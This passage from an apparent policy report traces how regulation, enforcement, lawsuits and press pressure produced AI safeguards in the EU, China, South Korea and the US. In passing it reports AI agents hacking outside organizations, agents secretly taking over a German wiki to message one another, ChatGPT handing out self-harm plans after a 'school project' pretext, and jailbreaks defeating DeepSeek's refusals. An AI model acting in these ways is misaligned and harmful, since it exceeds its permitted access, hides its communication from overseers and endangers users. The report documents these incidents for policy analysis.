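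### What companies did differently

xAI is the best candidate for a company that the code changed. It had missed the February 2025 deadline for the safety framework it promised in Seoul. On July 31 it said it would sign the safety chapter, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025), and it published its framework in August. SB 53 was also moving through California's legislature that summer, so the code is only a probable trigger.

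The code may also have changed which risks companies assess. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a severe risk in its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, then signed the code, which requires it to assess harmful manipulation. Google DeepMind added a threshold for manipulation to its framework in September 2025, two months after the code came out. The timing is weak evidence that the code prompted this, since DeepMind had already been studying manipulation.

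The reports on new models are harder to judge. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) explains that a report must describe the model and how the company assessed and reduced its risks. The full reports go to the AI Office, so outsiders can't tell whether they contain anything missing from the public system cards.

The EU also got access to Anthropic's Mythos 5, though slowly. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reported in June 2026 that Anthropic had offered the model to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. In the same report, Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said companies would soon have to grant access when the AI Office needed it. ENISA started testing Mythos 5 in September, according to AFP's *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). By then there was a newer version, 5.1, which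 the EU couldn't use, as Nieuws.nl's *EU-cyberwaakhond test Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI* (2026) notes.

Anthropic made the offer shortly before the EU could have demanded access, which suggests that the EU's coming powers helped prompt it. The three-month wait may have had more to do with the US government, which on June 12 barred non-US citizens from accessing Mythos.

### The first months of enforcement

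The Commission can now fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of $50 billion, the maximum would be $1.5 billion, compared with $1 million per violation in California. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said in September 2026 that in extreme cases the Commission could also "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

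So far the Commission has requested information from developers, sending its first formal requests on August 24, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how some leading developers stopped people or AI from stealing models, how much access they gave outside evaluators, and how they monitored released models. It asked more than 30 companies about copyright. If a company ignores a first request, the Commission sends a second one and can then fine the company for not answering.

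OpenAI and Anthropic have received the most attention because their agents hacked outside organizations. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the office asked in November how many incidents there had been, how they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed. By December 6 it was reportedly preparing formal investigations of both companies but had not opened them (Stanciuc, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, 2026).

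The companies have a serious legal defense. The AI Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, by the European think tank cep, notes that the model involved was unreleased and the test internal. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the hacks could still count as a failure to assess risks. If that argument fails, the EU will have little power over laboratories before they release a model, which is when the worst incidents of 2026 happened.

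Incident reporting has a similar gap. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* explains that the code sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm, but has no obvious deadline for a model that behaves strangely without hurting anyone. OpenAI has filed a report with the Commission about agents that took over a dormant German wiki and used it to pass messages to one another for two months, leaving about 18,000 posts. Outside researchers found the agents, and OpenAI's leaders had known about them for weeks before the company confirmed the incident. The Commission wouldn't say when it received the report, but Regnier said that such reports had to be precise about what the company would do next.

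The AI Office may not have enough people for this work. In June only 40 of its 140 staff worked on safety. In an open letter that Uuk describes, The Future Society and two other nonprofits complain that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves, and ask the EU to build the capacity to check.

### China's filing and assessment system

China regulates AI services available to the public and checks them before launch. Since March 2022, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, has required companies to file details of recommendation algorithms that could influence public opinion. The generative AI measures of August 2023 extended filing to chatbots and similar services and added a security assessment. The regulator had registered 302 generative AI services by the end of 2024. Services offered only outside China are exempt.

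A technical standard from February 2024 shows what the assessment involves:

1. The company samples its training data and rejects any source in which more than 5 percent is illegal or harmful.
2. It writes at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks. At least 90 percent of the sampled answers must be acceptable.
3. The model must refuse at least 95 percent of a set of questions it shouldn't answer, and no more than 5 percent of a set it should.

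No American or European law contains pass marks like these. But the standard's first group of risks is content that violates "core socialist values", which puts criticism of the state alongside terrorism and pornography. A model can improve its score by refusing to discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre. Such refusals are censorship, so this report doesn't count them as a safeguard. The other groups include ordinary safety concerns such as discrimination, privacy violations and unreliable answers in areas like medicine. Companies have to pass both kinds of test, so a license to operate shows little about how safe a model is.

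Two other sets of Chinese rules have less to do with politics. Since September 2025, China has required AI-generated text, images, audio and video to carry labels, some visible to users and others hidden in the file. The EU's rules on labeling deepfakes and marking AI content took effect in August 2026. In December 2025, the Chinese regulator published draft rules for chatbots that imitate people. Companies would have to remind users to take a break after two hours, get a guardian's consent before offering emotional companionship to children, and have a person take over if a user talked about suicide.

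Catastrophic risks get much less attention. Under the 2024 standard, developers are supposed to watch for models that deceive people, copy themselves or help make weapons, but there is no pass mark for these behaviours. Seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed voluntary safety commitments in December 2024. Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI published a framework with thresholds for severe risks in July 2025, though most leading Chinese companies had no such policy.

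In September 2025 the US government's testing center reported that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8 percent for American models. The center had a political reason to make DeepSeek look bad, but the gap is very large. Passing China's assessment evidently didn't require much resistance to jailbreaks.

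### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's law took effect on January 22, 2026. Developers of models trained with at least 10^26 operations must identify and reduce risks throughout the model's life, set up a system for handling safety incidents, and report the results to the science ministry. Companies must also tell users when they are dealing with generative AI and label deepfakes.

The maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000, and the South Korean government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. A developer that neglects its safety duties faces a fine only if it also disobeys an order to correct the problem. The fine is small for a company that can afford to train a frontier model, so the penalty for such a company is mostly embarrassment.

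### How the three systems compare

| | EU | China | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold for the main safety duties | 10^25 operations | None | 10^26 operations |
| Before release | Report to the AI Office, for signatories | Security assessment and filing | No approval needed |
| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million | Depends on other laws | 30 million won |
| Foreign developers | Covered if their models are on the EU market | Covered if they serve the Chinese public, and the state can block them | Covered if they affect Korean users, and large ones need a local representative |

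The EU, China and South Korea all impose enforceable duties, but only China routinely makes companies pass a test before they launch. The EU has the largest fines and the broadest safety rules. China's rules have little direct effect on American frontier developers, since OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their models there.

| Safeguard | Roles | Highest level | Harm | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
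| EU duties for general-purpose models | Adopters: EU legislators. Implementers: developers. Enforcer: European Commission | Enforceable duty | Both | In force, with high-risk duties for other AI systems postponed |
| Reports to the AI Office before release | Originators: the code's drafters. Adopters and implementers: signatories. Enforcer: European Commission | Enforceable duty | Both | In force |
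| ENISA's access to Mythos 5 | Probable trigger: the EU's coming powers. Adopter: Anthropic. Implementers: Anthropic, ENISA | Internal procedure | Catastrophic | In force |
| China's security assessment, excluding censorship | Adopters: Chinese regulators. Implementers: developers. Enforcer: Cyberspace Administration | Enforceable duty | Present | In force |
| China's content labels | Adopters: Chinese regulators. Implementers: developers, platforms. Enforcer: Cyberspace Administration | Enforceable duty | Present | In force |
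| South Korea's safety duties | Adopter: National Assembly. Implementers: developers. Enforcer: science ministry | Enforceable duty | Both | In force, without fines for at least a year |

### Whether EU rules set practice worldwide

Other governments mostly haven't copied the EU's AI rules. South Korea, for example, chose the American compute threshold over the European one. If the Brussels effect were strong, governments would copy the EU's rules and companies would follow them everywhere. CSIS argues that American and European rules became similar because the same companies, researchers and campaigners helped shape both, and that EU negotiators used Biden's order as a benchmark.

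Companies can also vary their products by region. Meta kept its image-reading Llama models out of the EU in 2024, citing unpredictable regulation, and its 2025 license for Llama 4 didn't let companies based in the EU use the model directly. Apple turned to Alibaba for the AI features on iPhones sold in China. European privacy and competition rules also delayed some products, so the AI Act was not the cause of every delay.

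Companies can easily change labels, features and release dates from one country to the next. The security of model weights and the tests on a new model are much harder to vary, because a company usually trains one model for the whole world. If the EU makes OpenAI guard its weights better, Americans benefit too. The Brussels effect should therefore be strongest for measures taken inside the laboratory, but the AI Act is weakest there because it exempts research.

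## What privacy, consumer protection and export control law produced

The EU enacted the AI Act in June 2024 but couldn't fine a general-purpose model developer under it until August 2026. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, restricted ChatGPT ten days after a data breach in March 2023. It used the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an EU privacy law that had applied since 2018.

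Regulators can act faster under older laws because legislators don't have to pass anything new. The regulators already have staff, powers and penalties, and a company can dispute whether a law covers its product but can't lobby for a milder draft. However, nobody wrote these laws with chatbots in mind, so regulators can only demand measures they can justify on grounds of privacy, consumer protection or national security.

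### How Italy changed ChatGPT

On March 30, 2023, the Garante issued an emergency order requiring OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy, and OpenAI took ChatGPT offline there. The Garante acted on press reports of the breach, according to the Tribunale di Roma (2026), the court that later reviewed the case. The Garante's *provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024) gives further reasons, including inaccurate personal data in ChatGPT's answers and the lack of any age check on a service meant for people over 13.

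The two sides met by video on April 5, and OpenAI offered to cooperate. In the Garante's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023), the authority made nine demands. OpenAI had to:

1. publish a notice explaining how it trained models on people's data, including data about people who had never used ChatGPT
2. let those people object
3. let people correct false information about themselves, or have their data erased if correction was technically impossible
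4. show users its privacy notice before they signed up
5. stop relying on its contract with users as the legal basis for training on their data
6. let users object to training on their chats
7. ask everyone in Italy for their age and turn away minors
8. submit a plan by May 31 for proper age verification
9. run an information campaign in the Italian media by May 15

The first seven were due by April 30, and the Garante promised to suspend the ban once OpenAI had met them. ChatGPT returned on April 28, as Fortune (2023) reported. According to Privacy Laws & Business' *Italy's Garante imposes and then withdraws a ban on ChatGPT*, OpenAI said that people could now ask it to erase inaccurate information, that the sign-up page linked to a longer privacy policy, and that a form let users across Europe keep their chats out of training.

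The evidence that the regulator caused these changes is unusually good, since its demands, deadline and conditions for lifting the ban are all public. Some of the changes were quite weak, though. The age gate relied on the age users typed in, so a child could get past it by lying. According to ThePrint, people who objected to ChatGPT using their data had to supply detailed personal information, including prompts that showed it was doing so.

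The Garante had the most leverage while ChatGPT was offline. It later accused OpenAI of failing to run the information campaign, one of the two demands with deadlines after the service returned.

### The fine that didn't survive

In November 2024 Italy's privacy regulator, the Garante, fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month publicity campaign. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With First AI GDPR Fine by Italian Privacy Body* (2024) describes the fine as the first for generative AI under the GDPR. The Garante found that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on personal data without first establishing a legal basis. It also accused the company of not reporting a data breach and not checking users' ages.

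The Rome court annulled the whole decision on March 18, 2026. Under the GDPR, a company with its main EU office in one country normally answers to that country's regulator for processing that affects several countries. Ireland's regulator had recognized OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as that office in February 2024, three weeks after the Garante opened its formal case. The Garante argued that it could still punish violations completed before then. The court ruled that the Garante should have sent the case to Ireland, as some other national regulators had done with theirs, because it had not yet reached a final decision.

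The judge accepted the first of OpenAI's ten objections to the Garante's decision, which was about jurisdiction, and did not rule on the other nine. The court therefore never decided whether OpenAI had a legal basis for its training, and Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) is wrong to claim that the ruling "overturns the substance" of the decision.

The annulment also did not affect the April 2023 demands, so the product changes did not depend on the fine. The court noted that national regulators can still take provisional measures in urgent cases. Italy's regulator could probably restrict ChatGPT again in an emergency, but a lasting penalty would normally have to come from Ireland's regulator.

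### Replika, DeepSeek and Clearview

The Garante had already acted against a smaller company, Luka, the American developer of the companion chatbot Replika. In February 2023 it ordered Luka to stop processing Italians' data, partly because the app had no real age check and gave children sexual replies. Luka later added an age check, which the Garante found inadequate when it fined the company €5 million in 2025. Replika also removed erotic role-play around the time of the first order, but the timing alone doesn't show that the order caused the change.

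In January 2025 the Garante asked the Chinese company DeepSeek what data it collected and where it stored that data. DeepSeek replied that it didn't operate in Italy and that European law didn't apply to it. The Garante ordered it to stop processing Italians' data, and the app disappeared from Italian app stores. A ban leads a company to improve its product only if the company wants to return to the market, and DeepSeek, unlike OpenAI, didn't negotiate a list of improvements.

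Clearview AI collected billions of photos from the web to build a face-search tool for police and businesses. A 2008 Illinois law requires companies to get consent before collecting faceprints and, unusually, lets ordinary people sue over violations. The American Civil Liberties Union and other groups sued Clearview under this law in 2020. In the 2022 settlement, Clearview accepted a permanent nationwide ban on giving most private companies access to its database. It also agreed not to sell to Illinois police or other state bodies for five years, and to let Illinois residents block searches for their faces. Clearview could still sell to police elsewhere, who were its main customers.

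### Orders to delete models

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a ban on "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". A practice is deceptive if it misleads customers. It is unfair if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that people can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. Neither definition depends on the technology involved.

In 2021 the FTC used this ban against Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app called Ever. The agency alleged that Everalbum had misled users about face recognition, kept photos after promising to delete them, and used customers' photos to develop face recognition technology. Under the settlement, the company had to delete the photos and the models it trained on them. Requiring deletion is a better deterrent than a small fine, because a company that only pays a fine can keep the model it built from the misused data.

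The remedy becomes harder to use as models get bigger. Developers can't reliably remove one person's data from a trained model, so the whole model must be deleted. A photo app can survive that, but a regulator would hesitate much longer before ordering the deletion of a language model that cost a billion dollars and had hundreds of millions of users.

In December 2023 the FTC banned the pharmacy chain Rite Aid for five years from using facial recognition for surveillance. The agency said that between 2012 and 2020 the chain's software had wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters, more often in Black and Asian neighborhoods, and that employees had followed, searched or publicly accused some of them. The FTC also ordered Rite Aid to delete the images and any algorithms built from them. Rite Aid had stopped using the software more than three years before the ban, and it closed its last stores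 in 2025.

The FTC can also reverse its own settlements. In December 2024, Rytr, which sells an AI writing service, settled with the FTC by agreeing to stop offering a feature that wrote customer reviews. The agency canceled the settlement a year later. Inside Privacy calls the cancellation the FTC's first action under President Trump's AI Action Plan, which directed the agency to look for past orders that "unduly burden AI innovation".

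The FTC's legal reasons in its *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* are fairly strong. Some users had generated hundreds or thousands of reviews, but the original complaint never alleged that anyone had published a false one. The FTC also acknowledged in it that the tool had honest uses, such as drafting a review for a customer to edit. The claim about innovation is weaker, since the original order only stopped one company from selling one feature. Control of the commission had changed between the two orders, though the law had not. Andrew Ferguson, who had voted against the settlement in 2024, was now the chairman.

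### Chatbots and the attorneys general

In September 2025 the FTC ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how they tested companion chatbots for harm to children. It also asked how they made money from user engagement, how they approved chatbot characters, and how they enforced their age limits. The FTC (2025) issued the orders under its power to conduct studies that have no specific law enforcement purpose. The inquiry could embarrass a company or give the FTC material for a later case, but it couldn't require a company to change its chatbot.

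State attorneys general also began with requests, and the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) lists several of their joint letters. In two letters from 2025, they asked AI companies to stop chatbots from having sexual conversations with children and to deal with flattering or delusional answers. In a 2026 letter, they demanded that xAI stop its chatbot Grok from producing sexual images of people without their consent.

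Character.AI had voluntarily restricted minors' access to some features. During its parent company's bankruptcy, 40 attorneys general warned the court on October 14, 2026 that a buyer could reverse the restrictions, and asked for protections in any sale. If the court agrees, the restrictions could become binding on the next owner.

On the same day, eight states sued OpenAI in their own courts, joining Florida, which had sued in June. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) explain in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the main accusation is that OpenAI deceived parents and other users by telling them ChatGPT was safe. The states cite cases involving suicide, violence and dangerous medical advice, and accuse the company of collecting children's data without proper consent. They also bring up the Hugging Face hack, and Iowa has a separate claim about how OpenAI tests autonomous agents.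 The suits are too recent to have changed any product.

The FTC is also investigating the hacks. In September 2026 it confirmed that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) cites an unnamed source who said the agency sent Anthropic and OpenAI demands of more than 50 pages each in October. The demands cover security incidents, safeguards and marketing, and the FTC plans to make top executives testify.

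### Chips and model weights

Export control law lets the US government stop a sale before any harm has occurred. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, decides which goods need an export license and for which buyers. Its rule of October 7, 2022, restricted exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China (Wilson Sonsini, *BIS Implements New Semiconductor- and Supercomputer-related Export Controls and End-Use Controls*, 2022). Since November 2023, exporters have also needed a license to sell these chips to Chinese companies' offices and subsidiaries abroad (BIS, *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*, 2026).

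In January 2025, the Biden administration issued a much broader rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* explains that the rule expanded the chip controls and added controls on the weights of the most advanced closed models, whose developers keep the weights private. According to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, the rule offered buyers and countries access to the best American chips and models if they accepted safety and security measures.

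Most of the rule was due to apply from May 15, 2025. Two days earlier, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and told officials not to enforce it. BIS did not formally remove most of the rule, including the category for model weights, until November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). By then, the government had restricted models in another way, through a June 2026 directive that barred non-US citizens from Anthropic's Mythos and Fable.

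The rule that replaced it on November 19, 2026, closes a loophole that let Chinese companies rent the chips in other countries when they couldn't import them. An exporter now needs a license if it knows that the chips will go to a data center that provides significant computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", or roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which is small for frontier training. Linked data centers count together, so an operator can't avoid the rule by splitting a customer's computing across several sites. Data centers that already serve such customers have until February 17, 2027, to get a license.

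### Safeguards or rivalry

BIS (2026) says the remote-access rule aims to protect national security and stop companies from getting around existing controls. Morrison Foerster describes the series of export controls since 2022 as an effort to limit the computing power Chinese companies can use for frontier models, both military and civilian.

The chip rules depend on where the customer is based, so Chinese developers need a license and American ones don't, regardless of their safety practices. The safety argument for the rules is that they may slow a rival's military use of AI, and that they keep some computing power away from developers that American regulators can't inspect. But they don't make any particular model safer, so they are mainly rivalry measures, though they may reduce some risks.

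The security conditions attached to chip sales have a better claim to be safeguards, because they can make it harder to steal or misuse a model. These conditions changed with each rule:

- A 2024 program let approved foreign data centers receive chips without a separate license for each shipment. Export Compliance Daily (2024) reports that the host country had to assure the US government that the technology would be "safe and secure".
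- The January 2025 rule included baseline security duties for approved data centers, which Hogan Lovells says were due to start in January 2026. The government had stopped enforcing the rule by then.
- BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) set terms for selling some chips to China. The text in the Federal Register requires buyers to screen their customers and prevent unauthorized remote access. It also limits shipments to China and Macau to half the number sold for use in the United States.
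- The November 2026 rule gives data center operators a strong reason to find out who owns their customers.

The two 2026 rules are mostly about who uses the chips. The January 2025 rule came closest to making data centers protect AI models from theft, but the government abandoned it before it could have any effect.

These are the entries under the coding rule. The inquiries and pending lawsuits have no entries because they haven't yet produced a safeguard.

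| Safeguard | Roles | Highest level | Harm | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's data rights and age gate in Italy | Originator, trigger and enforcer: Garante. Adopter and implementer: OpenAI | Enforceable duty | Present | In force |
| Replika's age check | Trigger and enforcer: Garante. Adopter and implementer: Luka | Enforceable duty | Present | Unknown |
| Limits on Clearview's sales | Trigger: civil liberties groups' lawsuit. Adopter and implementer: Clearview. Enforcer: Illinois court | Enforceable duty | Present | In force |
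| Deletion of Everalbum's models | Trigger and enforcer: FTC. Adopter and implementer: Everalbum | Enforceable duty | Present | In force |
| Rite Aid's facial recognition ban | Trigger and enforcer: FTC. Adopter and implementer: Rite Aid | Enforceable duty | Present | Ended in practice when the chain closed |
| Rytr's ban on review writing | Trigger and enforcer: FTC. Adopter and implementer: Rytr | Enforceable duty | Present | Rolled back |
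| Controls on chips for China | Adopter and enforcer: BIS. Implementers: exporters, data centers | Enforceable duty | Catastrophic, as a side effect | In force |
| Model-weight controls and data center security duties of January 2025 | Adopter: BIS | Enforceable duty, never enforced | Catastrophic | Rolled back |

### What older law misses

None of these laws requires developers to test a model for severe risks. Italy's nine demands concern personal data and children, and a chatbot that gave clear instructions for making a virus could have met all of them. The FTC can punish a company for lying about its safety tests, but it would find it much harder to accuse a company of deception if the company said nothing about testing.

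Privacy and consumer regulators also tend to act late. Clearview had collected billions of photos before anyone sued, and the FTC banned Rite Aid's system years after the chain had switched it off. Regulators can sometimes act before anyone is injured. The Garante acted partly because of the risk to children, and the FTC's definition of unfairness includes likely harm. But the FTC still has to connect that harm to consumers, which is difficult when an unreleased model hacks another company's servers. It will face this problem in its investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic.

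## How lawsuits, campaigns, staff and the press forced changes

Families, campaigners, reporters and employees can act without a law that covers the harm, which a regulator needs. Someone documents a harm and publicizes it, and the company then faces consequences such as damages, lost customers or a stricter law. It changes the product once doing so seems less harmful to its business than leaving it alone. These groups usually trigger the change, and the company adopts and implements it.

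### Parental controls in ChatGPT

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI and Sam Altman on August 26. Their *Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2025) makes seven claims, including defective design, failure to warn and wrongful death. According to Tech Policy Press, they asked for damages and an order requiring age verification and parental controls. OpenAI launched parental controls on September 29.

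Several other things happened around the same time, so the dates matter.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 2025 | State Senator Steve Padilla introduces SB 243, a California bill on companion chatbots |
| August 26 | The Raines sue, and OpenAI says parental controls are coming "soon" |
| September 2 | OpenAI promises the controls within a month |
| September 5 | The attorneys general of California and Delaware write to OpenAI about child safety |
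| September 11 | The FTC announces its inquiry into companion chatbots |
| September 16 | Adam's father and Megan Garcia testify at a US Senate hearing |
| September 29 | OpenAI launches the controls |
| October 13 | Governor Newsom signs SB 243 |

The FTC inquiry and the Senate hearing came after OpenAI had set its deadline, so neither can explain the decision, and both fail what Collier calls a hoop test. They may have made the deadline harder for OpenAI to miss. The hearing is a more plausible explanation for OpenAI's system to estimate users' ages, since the company announced that same day that it was building one.

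SB 243 was pending early enough to have an influence, but it didn't require parental controls. The law, which took effect in January 2026, requires companies to have a procedure for dealing with suicidal users and, every three hours, to remind users they know are minors that they are talking to a machine and should take a break. Its main contribution was letting injured users sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

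The evidence for the lawsuit's influence is better. In *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), published the day the Raine family filed its wrongful death suit, OpenAI said it had planned to wait until its next major update, but "recent heartbreaking cases" had persuaded it to share more now. It didn't name the Raines. It also admitted that ChatGPT's safeguards could weaken in long conversations.

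However, OpenAI said a week later, in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025), that it had begun building family features "earlier this year". As a defendant, OpenAI had a reason to say this, but it's probably true, because a month is very little time to design, build and test linked accounts and an alert system from scratch. The lawsuit most likely brought the launch forward.

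An earlier warning had less effect. Fortune (2025) describes a test in early August in which researchers at the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, posed as 13-year-olds. ChatGPT typically warned them about risky behavior, then gave them detailed plans for drug use, extreme diets or self-injury once they said it was for a school project. OpenAI still had no launch date when the Raines sued. Only a few weeks separated the test from the lawsuit, so the comparison is suggestive at best. The lawsuit's effect also can't be separated from the effect of its publicity, because *The New York Times* published a long account of Adam's death on the day his parents filed.

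The two attorneys general probably affected the design of OpenAI's parental controls. They had unusual leverage because OpenAI needed their cooperation to restructure itself as a more conventional company. OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025) says that both of them and the advocacy group Common Sense Media informed the company's approach.

The controls let a parent set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable and turn off features such as voice and image generation. Linked accounts also get less sexual and violent content by default. If the system detects signs that a teenager may be considering self-harm, trained staff review the case and may alert the parents. The controls had an obvious weakness because the teenager had to accept the link and could later undo it, although the parent would get a notification. In February 2026, OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026)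 reported "encouraging engagement from families" but gave no numbers.

OpenAI began to rely less on parents in August 2026, when it announced in *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) that users automatically get the teenage version if they give an age between 13 and 17 or the system estimates that they are under 18.

No court had ordered any of these changes. The Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) reports that a San Francisco judge grouped the Raines' case with 12 others in January 2026. Another judge was still approving the plaintiffs' lead lawyers in August, nearly a year after the Raines sued, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). Bernard and Hendrix report that more private plaintiffs sued in October.

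### Character.AI's ban for minors

Megan Garcia's case against Character.AI took longer to produce a big change. Her son, Sewell Setzer III, was 14 when he died in February 2024 after a long, sexualized relationship with one of the company's chatbots. Character.AI announced extra safety features on the day she sued in October 2024, and introduced a separate model for teenagers that December. In May 2025 the judge let most of the claims go ahead. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) notes that the judge also rejected the company's argument that the First Amendment protected chatbot output.

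On October 29, 2025, a year after Garcia sued, Character.AI announced that it would bar under-18s from open-ended conversations with its chatbots by November 25. This went much further than parental controls, since it took the main product away from minors. The company said minors made up under 10 percent of its users, which limited the effect on its business.

Garcia's lawsuit probably helped trigger this decision, but it can't explain it alone. More families had sued in the meantime, the FTC was asking questions, and one day before the announcement, two senators had introduced a bill to ban companion chatbots for minors. Character.AI cited news reports and questions from regulators. Garcia's case started much of that attention, but the company might have kept making small changes if only one family had sued.

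The parties agreed to settle in January 2026. The court dismissed the case and gave them 90 days to finalize the deal or reopen the case (JURIST, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*, 2026). The agreement also included Character.AI's founders and Google (Duffy, CNN, *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*). The companies did not disclose the terms, and the court filings contain no admission of liability (Fortune, 2026).

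A settlement like this compensates a family but leaves later plaintiffs without a verdict to cite. Outsiders also can't tell whether it obliges Character.AI to keep its ban. In October 2026, 40 attorneys general asked a bankruptcy court to protect minors in any sale, so they evidently didn't think they could count on such an obligation.

### Sexual deepfakes

In October 2023, a classmate of Elliston Berry, a 14-year-old in Texas, used an app to make fake nude pictures of her and shared them on Snapchat. Her family spent months trying to get them removed, and succeeded only after Senator Ted Cruz's office contacted Snapchat. Cruz and Senator Amy Klobuchar introduced the Take It Down Act in 2024. Berry, other victims and Melania Trump campaigned for it. The House passed it by 409 votes to 2, and President Trump signed it in May 2025.

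The act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of someone without consent, including AI-generated ones. Platforms must remove them within 48 hours of a valid request, a duty the FTC has enforced since May 2026. Digital rights groups such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation warned that people would abuse the process to get lawful material removed, because platforms have little time to check a complaint and risk a penalty only if they leave an image up.

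The act deals with published pictures but does little about the tools that make them. That gap became clear within months. At the end of December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok, xAI's chatbot, to undress women in photos that other people had posted, and it often complied in public. The Center for Countering Digital Hate later estimated that Grok had produced about three million sexualized images in 11 days, including roughly 23,000 that appeared to show children.

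xAI first reacted on January 9, 2026, by limiting Grok's image tool on X to paying subscribers, which mostly meant charging for the abuse. Indonesia and Malaysia then blocked Grok. Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, opened an investigation on January 12, and California's attorney general followed on January 14. Later that day, X said it had stopped Grok from editing photos of real people into revealing clothing, including for subscribers. Campaigners had also put pressure on Apple and Google, whose app stores distributed it.

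The stricter limit came about two weeks after the first wide press coverage. The press and regulators almost certainly caused it, since xAI had shown no sign of wanting the limit, but they acted too close together to tell which mattered more. When Reuters reporters tested Grok a few weeks later, it still produced sexualized images in most of their attempts, even when they said the subjects had not consented.

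### Facial recognition

Campaigners against facial recognition began with *Gender Shades* (2018), a study in which Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three companies' software for guessing a person's sex from a photo. They used 1,270 pictures of members of parliament from Africa and Europe. The highest error rate was 0.8 percent for lighter-skinned men and 34.7 percent for darker-skinned women.

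A follow-up by Deborah Raji and Buolamwini (2019) measured what publicity had achieved. All three named companies had released better software:

| Company | Named in 2018 | Error for darker-skinned women, 2018 | Error in the follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% |

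There are no earlier figures for Amazon and Kairos, so they may have improved too. Still, the gap is large, and companies that could cut these errors so quickly could presumably have done so before anyone publicized them. The tests measured how accurately software guessed a person's sex, which is a different task from matching a face to a police database. In 2019 NIST tested matching software and found that many programs produced false matches 10 to 100 times more often for Black and Asian faces than for white ones.

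Better accuracy didn't satisfy people who objected to the surveillance itself. San Francisco banned its police and other city agencies from using facial recognition in May 2019, and Oakland, Boston and others followed. Portland, Oregon, also included private businesses such as shops in its 2020 ban. But New Orleans loosened its ban in 2022, and *The Washington Post* reported in 2024 that San Francisco police had asked officers elsewhere to run searches for them.

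In June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, three companies limited their sales of facial recognition within four days. IBM said it would stop offering general-purpose facial recognition, Amazon suspended police use of its software for a year, and Microsoft said it wouldn't sell the technology to US police until there was a national law. Researchers and civil liberties groups had been arguing for such limits for two years, and the protests led the companies to act when they did.

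Congress never passed that law. Amazon extended its suspension indefinitely in 2021, and Microsoft was still adding restrictions on police use to its terms in 2024. IBM has not kept its promise as well, since in 2023 it won a British government contract for a biometrics system that includes face matching. The withdrawals left the market to specialists such as Clearview AI, so they probably reduced police use of facial recognition by much less than readers would have expected from the headlines.

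### Pressure from staff

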